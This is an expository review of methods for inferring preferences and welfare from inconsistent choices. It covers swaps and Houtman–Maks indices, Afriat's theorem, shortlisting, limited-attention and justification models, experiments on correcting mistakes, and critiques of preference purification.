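| Ordering | Swaps for {a, b} | Swaps for {b, c} | Swaps for {a, c} | Swaps for {a, b, c} | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

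The best ordering is a, b, c, under which only the choice of c from {a, c} is a mistake. But the best ordering can change if the person faces some menus more often than others, even if she always makes the same choice from each menu.

| Share of {a, b} | Share of {b, c} | Share of {a, c} | Share of {a, b, c} | Best ordering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | a, b, c | 0.25 |
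| 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | c, a, b | 0.30 |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | b, c, a | 0.30 |
| 5% | 35% | 35% | 25% | a, b, c | 0.35 |

The third row ranks option a last, although she chooses it when all three are available. A shop that decides which menus she sees can change her inferred ordering without changing her behaviour. Repeated observations give better evidence of what she chooses from a menu, but not of which of her conflicting choices is the mistake.

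The best-fitting ordering also depends on how mistakes are counted. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) compares the swaps index with the Houtman–Maks index, which counts the choices an analyst must discard before the rest fit an ordering. Under the Houtman–Maks index, choosing the worst of three options counts the same as choosing the second best. With the frequencies in the last row, the ordering b, c, a contradicts 30% of her choices and a, b, c contradicts 35%, so b, c, a fits better by the Houtman–Maks index, although a, b, c fits better by the swaps index. Each index assumes how much worse one mistake is than another, which is already a simple theory of mistakes.

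### Spending data and Afriat's theorem

Economists often observe purchases at different prices instead of choices from short menus. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether such data fit a utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed.

If a shopper buys one bundle when another costs no more, she reveals that the first is at least as good. If the other bundle is strictly cheaper, she reveals that the first is better, because she could have bought the other and had money left to buy more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these relations that includes a "better than". By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases fits a continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. Without the requirement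 that utility increase, indifference between all bundles would fit any purchases.

Suppose a shopper spends £12 a week on rice and beans. Rice costs £2 a kilo in week 1 and £1 in week 2, while beans cost £1 a kilo in week 1 and £2 in week 2. In week 2 she buys 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans, which would have cost £9 in week 1. Whether her purchases are consistent depends on what she bought in week 1.

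| Week 1 purchase (kilos of rice, beans) | Cost of that purchase in week 2 | Does a utility function fit? | Afriat's measure of waste | Purchases to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3⅔, 4⅔ | £13 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | £12 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 2 | £9 | no | 25% | 1 |

Afriat's proof turns GARP into a set of inequalities. We look for a utility u for each purchase and a positive value λ for an extra pound in each week. The inequalities require that, at any week's prices, no other purchase be better than that week's purchase by more than its extra cost is worth. In the first row they are

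u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(9 − 12)

u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂(13 − 12)

One solution is u₁ = 3, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3. We can then define a bundle's utility as the smaller of c₁ − 9 and 3c₂ − 36, where c₁ and c₂ are its costs at week 1 and week 2 prices. The two purchases have utilities of 3 and 0, and in each week the shopper could not have afforded a bundle with higher utility than the one they bought that week.

In the second row, the last bracket becomes 12 − 12, so u₁ cannot exceed u₂. But the first inequality requires u₁ to exceed u₂ by at least 3λ₁, so there is no solution.

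### Measuring how far spending is from consistent

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest fraction e for which the violation disappears when the budget in every comparison is cut to e times what the shopper spent. In the third row, each week's purchase would have cost only £9 at the other week's prices, so the cycle disappears when e falls to 9/12, or 0.75. The waste is measured as 1 − e, or 25%. Whatever the shopper's utility function, in at least one week she could have bought something at least as good for £9 instead of £12.

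In the second row, the index measures zero waste even though no increasing utility function fits the purchases, because the violation disappears as soon as e is even slightly below 1. Chen and colleagues call an index accurate if it is zero only when such a function fits, and continuous if tiny changes in the purchases never make it jump. They prove that no index can be both. Suppose we move the week 1 purchase gradually from the first row towards (4, 4). The data remain consistent until the purchase reaches (4, 4), so an index that has been zero up to then must either jump there, and not be continuous, or stay at zero, and not be accurate.

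The Houtman–Maks index is accurate but not continuous. Afriat's index is continuous, and so is the version of the swaps index for spending data, which measures how much of the budget set is better than what the shopper bought. Neither of these two is accurate, because each can be zero for inconsistent purchases, but this happens only when an arbitrarily small change would make the purchases consistent.

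A best-fitting utility function may not exist either. In the second row, if the shopper likes (2, 5) at least as much as (4, 4), she wasted at least £3 in week 1. If she prefers (4, 4), she wasted some money in week 2, because she could have bought slightly less than (4, 4) and still been at least as well off as with (2, 5). Some utility functions make this waste as small as we like, but none makes it zero, so for every function there is another that fits better. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the swaps index, a best-fitting function never exists when the data violate GARP. For Afriat's index, one exists only in rare cases.

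They suggest ranking one bundle above another if some utility function, and every other that fits the data at least as well, ranks them that way. The results can depend on the index used to measure fit. For data like those in the second row, Afriat's index ranks (4, 4) above (2, 5), but the Houtman–Maks index leaves them unranked. But Chen and colleagues got broadly similar estimates from three indices when they used American households' supermarket purchases to estimate how much more of other drinks would compensate households for a 25% cut in soda.

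### What consistent spending leaves open

A shopper can satisfy GARP and still make mistakes. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper buys claims that each pay out in one of two equally likely events. A claim on the first event costs 2 and a claim on the second costs 1. She buys one claim on the first event, though the same money would have bought two on the second and doubled her possible prize at the same odds. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so some increasing utility function fits her choice. But every such function ranks the smaller prize at least as high as the larger one.

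Even if a shopper makes no mistakes, her purchases leave many comparisons open. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask when every increasing and concave utility function that fits the data ranks one bundle above another. Suppose rice costs £1 a kilo and beans £2 in one week, and the prices are swapped in another. The shopper spends £10 each week, buying 8 kilos of rice and 1 of beans in the first, and 1 of rice and 8 of beans in the second. In either week, 3 kilos of each would have cost only £9, so both purchases are better than (3, 3). Concavity implies that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them, so any mixture of her purchases is also better than (3, 3). One such mixture is (7, 2), which combines six sevenths of the first purchase with one seventh of the second, though she never bought it. But we can't tell which of her two purchases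 she prefers, because neither was affordable when she bought the other.

Chambers and Echenique find that their ranking is typically highly incomplete, but it can still rule out some policies. They use several people's purchases to test whether a proposed division of goods could be efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If no utility functions that fit the purchases make the proposal efficient, a planner can reject it without knowing anyone's exact preferences. As long as the purchases remain consistent, more data can only add to this ranking, but it can remove comparisons that Bernheim and Rangel's relation has already made.

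## Can choice data show which theory of mistakes is right?

To rank a and c in the example data, an analyst has to assume something about how the person chose. Several theories of choice fit all four of her choices but imply different latent preferences.

### Removing options first

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti describe a person who makes a shortlist. She uses one criterion to remove options from the menu, then a second to choose among the rest. In the first step, she removes every option that is beaten by another on the menu, even if that other option is also removed. Either criterion can leave some pairs of options unranked.

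Suppose a café serves fish pie (a), a cheap curry (b) and an expensive curry (c). A diner likes the taste of the expensive curry best, then the pie, then the cheap curry. But she refuses to pay for the expensive curry when the cheap one is available.

| Menu | Removed | Left to compare on taste | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | nothing | a, b | a |
| {b, c} | c | b | b |
| {a, c} | nothing | a, c | c |
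| {a, b, c} | c | a, b | a |

These are the choices in the example data. An analyst who knew only the choices, and assumed shortlisting, could recover part of her reasoning.

1. She took c from {a, c}. If the first criterion had ranked c over a, it would also have removed a from the full menu, where she chose a. So the second criterion must rank c over a.
2. Since c beats a in the second step, c must have dropped out of the full menu in the first step. It was not a that removed c, because c survives in {a, c}. So the first criterion ranks b over c.
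3. Either criterion could account for the choice of a over b.

The analyst still has to decide which criterion reflects the diner's welfare. If her thrift is a habit she would like to lose, the taste ranking of c, a, b is the better guide. If she has good reasons to save money, she was right to take b over c.

Some choices can refute the shortlisting theory. An option that beats every other option in pairs survives the first step and beats whatever else survives, so a shortlister must choose it from the full menu. Of the 24 choice functions on three options, shortlisting therefore fits the six consistent ones and the six with cycles, but not the other 12. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) calls a reversal weak if the newly added option loses to the previously chosen one when the two are offered as a pair. For example, someone might prefer one camera to each of two others, but buy one of those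 others when all three are available. On menus of up to three options, shortlisting cannot produce a weak reversal. The reversal in the example data is strong, because adding b moves the choice from c to a, and b beats c.

### Overlooking options

In 2012, the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a theory in which a person has a consistent ranking but notices only some of the options and chooses the best of those. Its only assumption about attention is that removing an option she overlooks does not change which other options she notices.

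Therefore, if removing an option changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and preferred the one she took. In the example data, she takes a from the full menu but c when b is missing, so she noticed b and prefers a to b. Removing c from the full menu leaves her choice unchanged, so she may have overlooked it. The choices from pairs reveal no preference on their own, because she may have noticed only one option in each. From best to worst, her latent preference could be a, b, c; a, c, b; or c, a, b.

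Under this theory, an analyst learns nothing about the preferences of someone who chooses consistently, because that person may notice only the option they choose. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the theory to an existing experiment with ten options and could not infer any preferences for 63% of the participants. They then assumed that everyone notices at least two options on every menu. With this assumption, they could infer at least five of the 45 possible comparisons for every participant, and nine on average. More than 99% of the participants whose choices fit the original theory also fit the stricter version.

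The stricter theory cannot explain the example data. It assumes that a person notices both options in every pair, so each pairwise choice reveals a preference and the choices cannot form a cycle. The original theory fits all 24 choice functions on three options. With only three options, every preference inferred under it ranks the option chosen from the full menu above another option, so no two inferred preferences can conflict. Any choices from three options would fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the person overlooked anything.

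### Hiding a preference

People may also choose inconsistently because they are embarrassed by what they want. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes a person who considers only the options that rank first under some respectable preference, then chooses the one she truly likes best.

Ridout illustrates the theory with a 1979 experiment by Snyder and co-authors. Participants chose between two rooms showing films, one empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair. They typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but not when the films were the same. With different films, they could attribute their choice to the film.

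A participant's true ranking might be film 1 alone (c), then film 2 alone (a), then film 1 with the stranger (b). She thinks any respectable person would prefer company to watching the same film alone, so every ranking she considers respectable puts b above c.

- From {a, b}, she takes film 2 alone, because a respectable person might prefer film 2.
- From {b, c}, she takes film 1 with the stranger, because she has no excuse for avoiding the stranger.
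- From {a, c}, she takes film 1 alone, because neither room has a stranger in it.
- From {a, b, c}, she takes film 2 alone, because she cannot justify film 1 alone when film 1 with the stranger is available.

These choices again match the example data. If Ridout's theory is correct, they also reveal her whole true preference. She can justify a on the full menu, so she can justify it in {a, c}. She took c from that pair, so she must truly prefer c to a. She can also justify c in {a, c}, so some respectable preference ranks c above a. That preference cannot put c first on the full menu, or she would have taken c, so it must rank b first. She could therefore have justified b on the full menu, and her choice of a shows that she truly prefers a to b, which makes her true ranking c, a, b.

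### What the methods conclude from the same choices

The table below gives the option that each method ranks higher in each pair, with a dash where it gives no ranking.

| Method | a or b? | b or c? | a or c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing with varying standards, options seen in alphabetical order | – | – | c |
| Shortlisting, second criterion only | – | – | c |
| Limited attention | a | – | – |
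| Justification | a | c | c |
| Green and Hojman, if all orderings must agree | – | – | – |
| Petralia's measure of compromise | a | – | – |
| Bernheim and Rangel's relation | a | b | – |
| Nishimura's transitive core, all four choices | – | – | a |
| Swaps index, menus equally frequent | a | b | a |

The methods rank b and c differently, and also a and c. They all seem to rank a above b, but the ranking b, a, c also fits the choices if the person chose arbitrarily whenever she could not notice a difference.

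More choices can rule out some of these theories. For example, a weak reversal on three options would rule out shortlisting. But the remaining theories may still imply different rankings, and repeating the same menus will not help if she always answers the same way.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for preferences. They consider an observer who watches a person act and tries to infer two things: a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. If π is the person's behaviour, a pair fits when

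p(R) = π

Any reward function fits the policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

One explanation of the example data is that the person prefers a to b and b to c, and chooses the best option except from {a, c}. An equally good explanation is that she prefers c to b and b to a, and chooses the worst option except from {a, c}. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every explanation can be reversed in this way. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the data, so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward as its negative. The second description is barely longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

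Three other pairs fit any behaviour.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| None: all actions are equally good | Always produces the observed behaviour |
| To do exactly what the person does in each situation | Takes the best immediate action |
| To avoid doing what the person does in each situation | Takes the worst immediate action |

Nobody would accept these as accounts of what a person wants, but a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

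1. A program that describes any fitting pair can also produce the person's behaviour, with a short addition that applies the planner to the goal. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each pair in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. So these pairs are among the simplest that fit.
3. The true pair also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are. So it is probably more complex.

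Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for a suitable programming language, but present the third as a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what the buyers wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgement can change after they hear an argument.

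Acting on the wrong goal can lead to a large loss. Suppose that plans can score from 0 to 10 under one goal, and the chosen plan scores 7, which is 3 short of the best. Under the opposite goal, plans can score from −10 to 0, and the same plan scores −7, which is 7 short of the best. The two shortfalls always add up to the full range, so for any plan, at least one of them is half the range or more. An observer who cannot rule out either goal therefore cannot rule out a loss of that size.

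### Assumptions and replies

The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation of behaviour cannot help. The basic version treats behaviour as a fixed response to the current situation, though a "situation" can include everything that happened before. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as finding the largest reward or adding a minus sign take little code. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest description, but choosing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

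Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to repair the simplicity criterion. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude a planner that ignores the goal, because such a planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the goal, or only the planner, also fails, because the pairs in the table can put almost all their complexity in the other part. Requiring the goal and the planner to be similarly complex would exclude those three pairs, but a pair that uses one of the three in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. The mirror image would also remain, because its goal and planner are each about as complex as the original's.

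People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She might want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she might want to please Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases but estimates her chances differently. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell the two cases apart if they knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

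### Assuming that people are usually right

A simple normative assumption is that a person chooses the better of two options more than half the time. This rules out the possibility that she usually chooses the worse one. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves that this assumption can be enough to recover a preference from noisy choices between randomly drawn pairs. The estimate is the preference that disagrees least with the observed choices. It approaches the true preference as the number of choices grows, and the analyst does not need to know how often mistakes occur.

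The proof needs some further conditions, mainly that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very similar to x is strictly better than some option very similar to y. This rules out indifference between all options, which would fit all the data.

The method does not work for mistakes that people make most of the time. If the person in the example kept making the same pairwise choices, the assumption would imply that her preferences really are cyclic.

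Analysts can test the idea that people have stable preferences and make random mistakes. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between a safe and a risky option with the values people put on those options. In one set of 323 experiments and another of 424, about 80–90% were consistent with stable preferences and noise. The second set recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. Given each person's own valuation, their choices often looked inconsistent with stable preferences, so a theory of mistakes can fit a group's results without fitting the individuals in it.

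### Asking people to revise their choices

An analyst can also show people their conflicting choices and see what they change. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether they wanted certain rules to determine their choices, and 83% accepted transitivity. They then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to cause violations. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% violated it.

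Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to any choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing. All these decisions could affect their pay. To check that participants were not just trying to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Only 11% accepted the opposite of transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A.

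The table includes the two rules that the example data break, transitivity and menu consistency. Menu consistency requires someone who chooses an option from a menu of three to choose it from a pair as well.

| Response to a violation | Transitivity | Menu consistency | Opposite of transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 78% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 2% | 50% |
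| Changed nothing | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Made other changes | 12% | 2% | 27% |
| Number of violations | 41 | 63 | 22 |

Most participants who accepted transitivity but broke it therefore treated their choices as the mistake. Across all six standard rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of 468 violations, dropped the rule in 13%, and changed nothing in 37%.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data with methods that allow for several violations by the same person. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and menu consistency. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test of menu consistency online with 451 people. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared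 with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference was statistically significant, but people left most violations uncorrected. Also, 51% of participants accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have understood what they were accepting.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a different conclusion with a modified design. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. They classified violations as mistakes if the person accepted the rule and corrected all of them, and as intentional if the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Among the 237 participants in the main experiment, 73% of the transitivity violations that fell into one of these two categories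 were intentional.

That figure depends heavily on whom the analysis includes. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the share of intentional violations fell to 43%. But their wider definition also has a weakness, because it counts a violation as intentional when someone rejects a rule at first, breaks it and then changes nothing, though she may only be tired. Across all the rules they tested, about 71% of intentional violations came from people who had not changed their minds about the rule.

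These experiments can show whether people regard an inconsistency as a mistake, but an analyst also needs to know which choice was wrong. Suppose the person in the example sees all four of her choices again. If she switches from c to a in {a, c}, her choices fit the ranking a, b, c. If she instead switches from b to c in {b, c} and from a to c in the full menu, her choices fit the ranking c, a, b.

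The way an experimenter explains transitivity could influence which choice a participant changes. Suppose she chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Telling her "You chose a over b and b over c, so transitivity implies a over c" makes her choice of c over a look wrong. Starting from b over c and c over a instead makes her choice of a over b look wrong. An experimenter could check for this effect by varying which two choices come first.

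People also correct some inconsistencies without being given an explanation. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), an earlier version of Dohmen and Gerasimou's study of repeated choices, reports that significantly fewer people violated transitivity in the last round than in the first, and that the share who violated the weak axiom fell by 29 percentage points. An analyst who gives more weight to later choices assumes that people were learning what they preferred, not just learning to repeat themselves.

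### Changing the frame and watching the process

An analyst who can control how the options appear can test some theories directly. Suppose a person chooses c from {a, c} after seeing a first. If she is satisficing, c is better than a, and she should also choose c when she sees it first. Either c is good enough and she stops there, or neither option is good enough and she goes back to c as the better one. If she chooses a instead, satisficing with perfect recall cannot explain both choices. Basic shortlisting predicts that the order makes no difference.

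In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck use variation in frames to learn about preferences in a group. Suppose an employer randomly enrols half its workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and leaves the other half out unless they sign up. The plan ends up with 90% of the first half and 45% of the second.

| Type of worker | Share of all workers |
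|---|---|
| Joins under either default | 45% |
| Stays out under either default | 10% |
| Follows the default | 45% |

This calculation assumes that nobody does the opposite of the default. If workers who ignore the default choose what they prefer, 45 out of every 55 of them, or 82%, prefer to be in the plan. The choices do not show what workers who follow the default prefer, so between 45% and 90% of all workers could prefer to be in the plan. The analyst can narrow this range only by learning how people who follow the default differ from people who do not.

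Varying the frame does not always reveal a person's preferences. It fails, for example, with Benkert and Netzer's satisficer with fixed standards. Records of what people look at could separate some of the theories in the table of verdicts. When choosing from the full menu, a satisficer who sees the options in alphabetical order could stop at a and never look at b or c. A person with limited attention whose true ranking is c, a, b must notice b but miss c. A shortlister considers c and rejects it because of b. If an eye-tracker showed that the person choosing never looked at c, shortlisting would be a poor explanation.

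Eye-tracking would not distinguish the thrifty diner from someone hiding a preference, since both consider c and reject it. An analyst could instead make the choice anonymous or have someone else carry it out. Ridout cites an experiment by Hamman and co-authors in which people made openly selfish decisions when an agent acted for them. If the person took c from the full menu once nobody could connect her with the choice, that would support Ridout's explanation.

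Response times can also provide evidence about the strength of a preference, but only under an assumption about how strength affects speed.

### Should welfare depend on a model of choice?

Economists disagree about whether to use such theories when judging what is good for people. In a 2014 article, Manzini and Mariotti defended the model-based approach, in which an economist finds a model that explains a person's choices, then uses the preferences in that model to assess welfare. Bernheim and Rangel's approach is model-free, because it ranks options directly from the choices.

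A model-free ranking leaves many pairs unranked, and it can also be wrong. Freer and Nosratabadi credit Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay with pointing out that a model-free ranking can conflict with one based on limited attention. For example, suppose a shopper makes the following choices among four laptops.

| Menu | Choice | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {y, z, w} | y | {y, w} | w |
| {x, z, w} | z | {z, w} | w |
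| {x, y} | x | {x, y, z} | z |
| {x, y, w} | x | {x, y, z, w} | z |

She never buys y when x is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks x above y. But if her attention is limited, the first two rows imply the opposite. Removing z from {y, z, w} changes her choice from y to w, so y is better than z. Removing x from {x, z, w} changes her choice from z to w, so z is better than x. So y is better than x, and she must overlook y whenever x is available. Taking x off the shelf could help her find a laptop she prefers.

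Bernheim and Rangel could avoid the wrong answer by ignoring the choices she made when she overlooked y, but they would need evidence about how she chooses. This supports Manzini and Mariotti, because an analyst who needs a view of how she chooses anyway may as well state it as a model and test it.

Bernheim's objection, that economists often have little basis for such a model, is strongest when choices are the only evidence. In the example data, an analyst who assumed satisficing would rank c above a, and one who used the swaps index would rank a above c, though neither could point to a choice the other failed to explain. Evidence about attention, frames or revisions would weaken the objection by ruling out some of the models, but it would not settle every question about welfare. An analyst could know exactly how the diner chose her lunch and still not know whether her thrift or her taste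 should count toward her welfare.

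## Is there a latent preference to find, and does it define welfare?

Many methods for recovering a preference from inconsistent choices assume that a person has a consistent preference behind her behaviour and that satisfying it is good for her. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A man about to drink petrol because he thinks it is water may rank drinks consistently, but acting on his ranking will harm him. The diner in the café may have no settled ranking of her three lunches, even if satisfying her clear preferences, such as avoiding food poisoning, is good for her.

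### Preference purification

Infante and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is a latent preference to find. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They find this practice in Salant and Rubinstein's work and in Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's case for nudges.

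Explaining an inconsistency does not necessarily show which choice was wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students said whether they would rather have a coffee mug or each of several sums of money. Others received the mug first, then said whether they would sell it for each sum. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, which explains the gap but does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

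Sunstein and Thaler judge welfare by what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard on Joe, a hypothetical customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations.

1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake and the fruit would affect his health and his enjoyment.
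2. To rank them, he must also decide how much health matters compared with enjoyment. Intelligence helps only if there is a correct answer to find, and neither economics nor psychology gives us a reason to think there always is.
3. If there is no correct answer, he has no preference between the two. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent one, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it.

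So removing every limitation could leave the inconsistency in place. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. We could not know which ranking he would invent, and we would have little reason to treat it as Joe's.

Infante and colleagues say that purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use this picture explain the faults psychologically but assume that the inner agent reasons consistently. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Even if we identify the inner agent with slow thinking, there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking by itself, because slow thinking evolved later and may mainly assist the fast kind.

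The criticism does not cover every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a household is probably making a mistake if it pays more than necessary for identical electricity. In that case, prices rank the options independently of the customer's judgement. The SuperReasoner argument also leaves open whether a particular Joe has a latent preference. He might care far more about health than enjoyment and take the cake only because he did not see the fruit.

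### Preferences made on the spot

Some psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran the social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. The same researchers describe its design in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. They offered postgraduate business students products worth between $10 and $100, including wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. Each student first said whether they would buy a product at a dollar price matching the last two digits of their social security number ($23 for a number ending in 23). The students then stated the most they would pay.

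Students whose last two Social Security digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet each student's valuations were consistent with one another, rising and falling with obvious differences in quality and quantity. An analyst who saw only one student's answers might infer a stable preference, even though different digits would have produced different answers. Consistent choices therefore do not prove that a latent preference exists either.

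Later experimenters who repeated the procedure with ordinary goods found much weaker effects, so gaps this large may not be typical. The numbers also mainly affected how students compared goods with money. A student could consistently prefer good wine to bad wine without having a stable view of how much money either is worth.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, suspects that people construct most of their overall judgements only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. Until then, someone may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but have no overall sense of well-being. To reach a judgement, she weighs these feelings against each other, and the weights can depend on what she is focusing on.

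Suppose a worker rates an apple 8 for health and 4 for taste, and a slice of cake 2 for health and 9 for taste.

| Weight on health | Weight on taste | Apple | Cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 4.8 | apple |
| 30% | 70% | 5.2 | 6.9 | cake |

Her ratings of each snack's health and taste are the same in both rows. Nothing in those ratings supports calling the first set of weights her true preference and the second a distortion. Even if she used the first set on most days, Bernheim would conclude only that she usually weighs health and taste in a similar way.

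### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposes valuing people's opportunities instead of ranking options for them. Under the opportunity criterion in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, adding options to a person's menu makes her better off, whatever she then chooses. In the example data, {a, b, c} is better for her than {a, c}, even though adding b changes her choice from c to a. The criterion cannot rank {a, b} against {b, c}, because neither menu contains the other.

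Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this to choosing a pension. A 30-year-old can prefer a larger pension to a smaller one without knowing whether, at 70, she will want to spend it on a cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens like her, who are deciding what they want from markets and governments, rather than to a planner who wants to know what is good for them.

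Some people would rather have fewer options. A shopper who cannot resist a new hypermarket might wish it had never opened, and Sugden concedes that he says relatively little in his book about people who recognise such problems in themselves. In a market, one person's purchases change the prices other people face, so Sugden also considers which trades groups of people could make with one another. By a version of this second criterion, joining two separate markets is an improvement even if the new prices leave some people with fewer options.

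### Discarding only demonstrable mistakes

Bernheim also rejects the idea of true preferences in people's heads but still bases welfare on choice. He distinguishes direct judgements, about things a person wants for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about ways of getting them. In his example, Norma wants fruit and has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has seen inside both, but misremembers the pears as bananas and takes the yellow box.

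Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with true preferences, then infer true preferences from choices that are not mistakes. To avoid this circle, Bernheim requires evidence of two things:

- Norma misunderstood her options, given the information she had.
- She would have chosen differently if she had understood them.

If she takes the red box after looking inside both, her original choice was a mistake. If she still takes the yellow one, she made the right choice for the wrong reason.

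All other choices count, even if they conflict. Bernheim applies the relation he developed with Rangel to them, so any pair on which the choices conflict stays unranked.

Sugden doubts that evidence of misunderstanding always shows which choice was wrong. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi asked people to value the same investment described in two ways. For example, $100 that grows by 7% a year for ten years is the same investment as $100 that becomes $197 after ten years. If someone values the two differently and does not understand compound interest, the researchers trust her valuation under the second description. Sugden objects that both descriptions are correct, like the same sentence in two languages, and that not knowing how to translate between them does not make either valuation a mistake.

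An experimenter could test whether people who have seen one description will pay to see the other. If people shown only the growth rate pay to learn the final sum, but people shown the final sum pay nothing to learn the rate, that would suggest that people care about the sum and would support Bernheim's interpretation.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but thinks Bernheim's approach survives it. Thoma poses a dilemma for believers in latent preferences. If a latent preference is an actual state of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If it is only what a person would prefer in ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. For example, a person might have no desire to read if they already knew everything,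 but reading may still be valuable to them today.

Thoma proposes starting from people's desires about features of the options, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty. These desires may be too imprecise to rank every snack. If a customer takes whichever snack is at eye level, each choice may be a reasonable way of weighing her desires, and there may be no fact about which snack is better for her. On this view, Bernheim's approach is right to leave such pairs unranked. It still overrules the choice of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies only because she thinks they contain meat.

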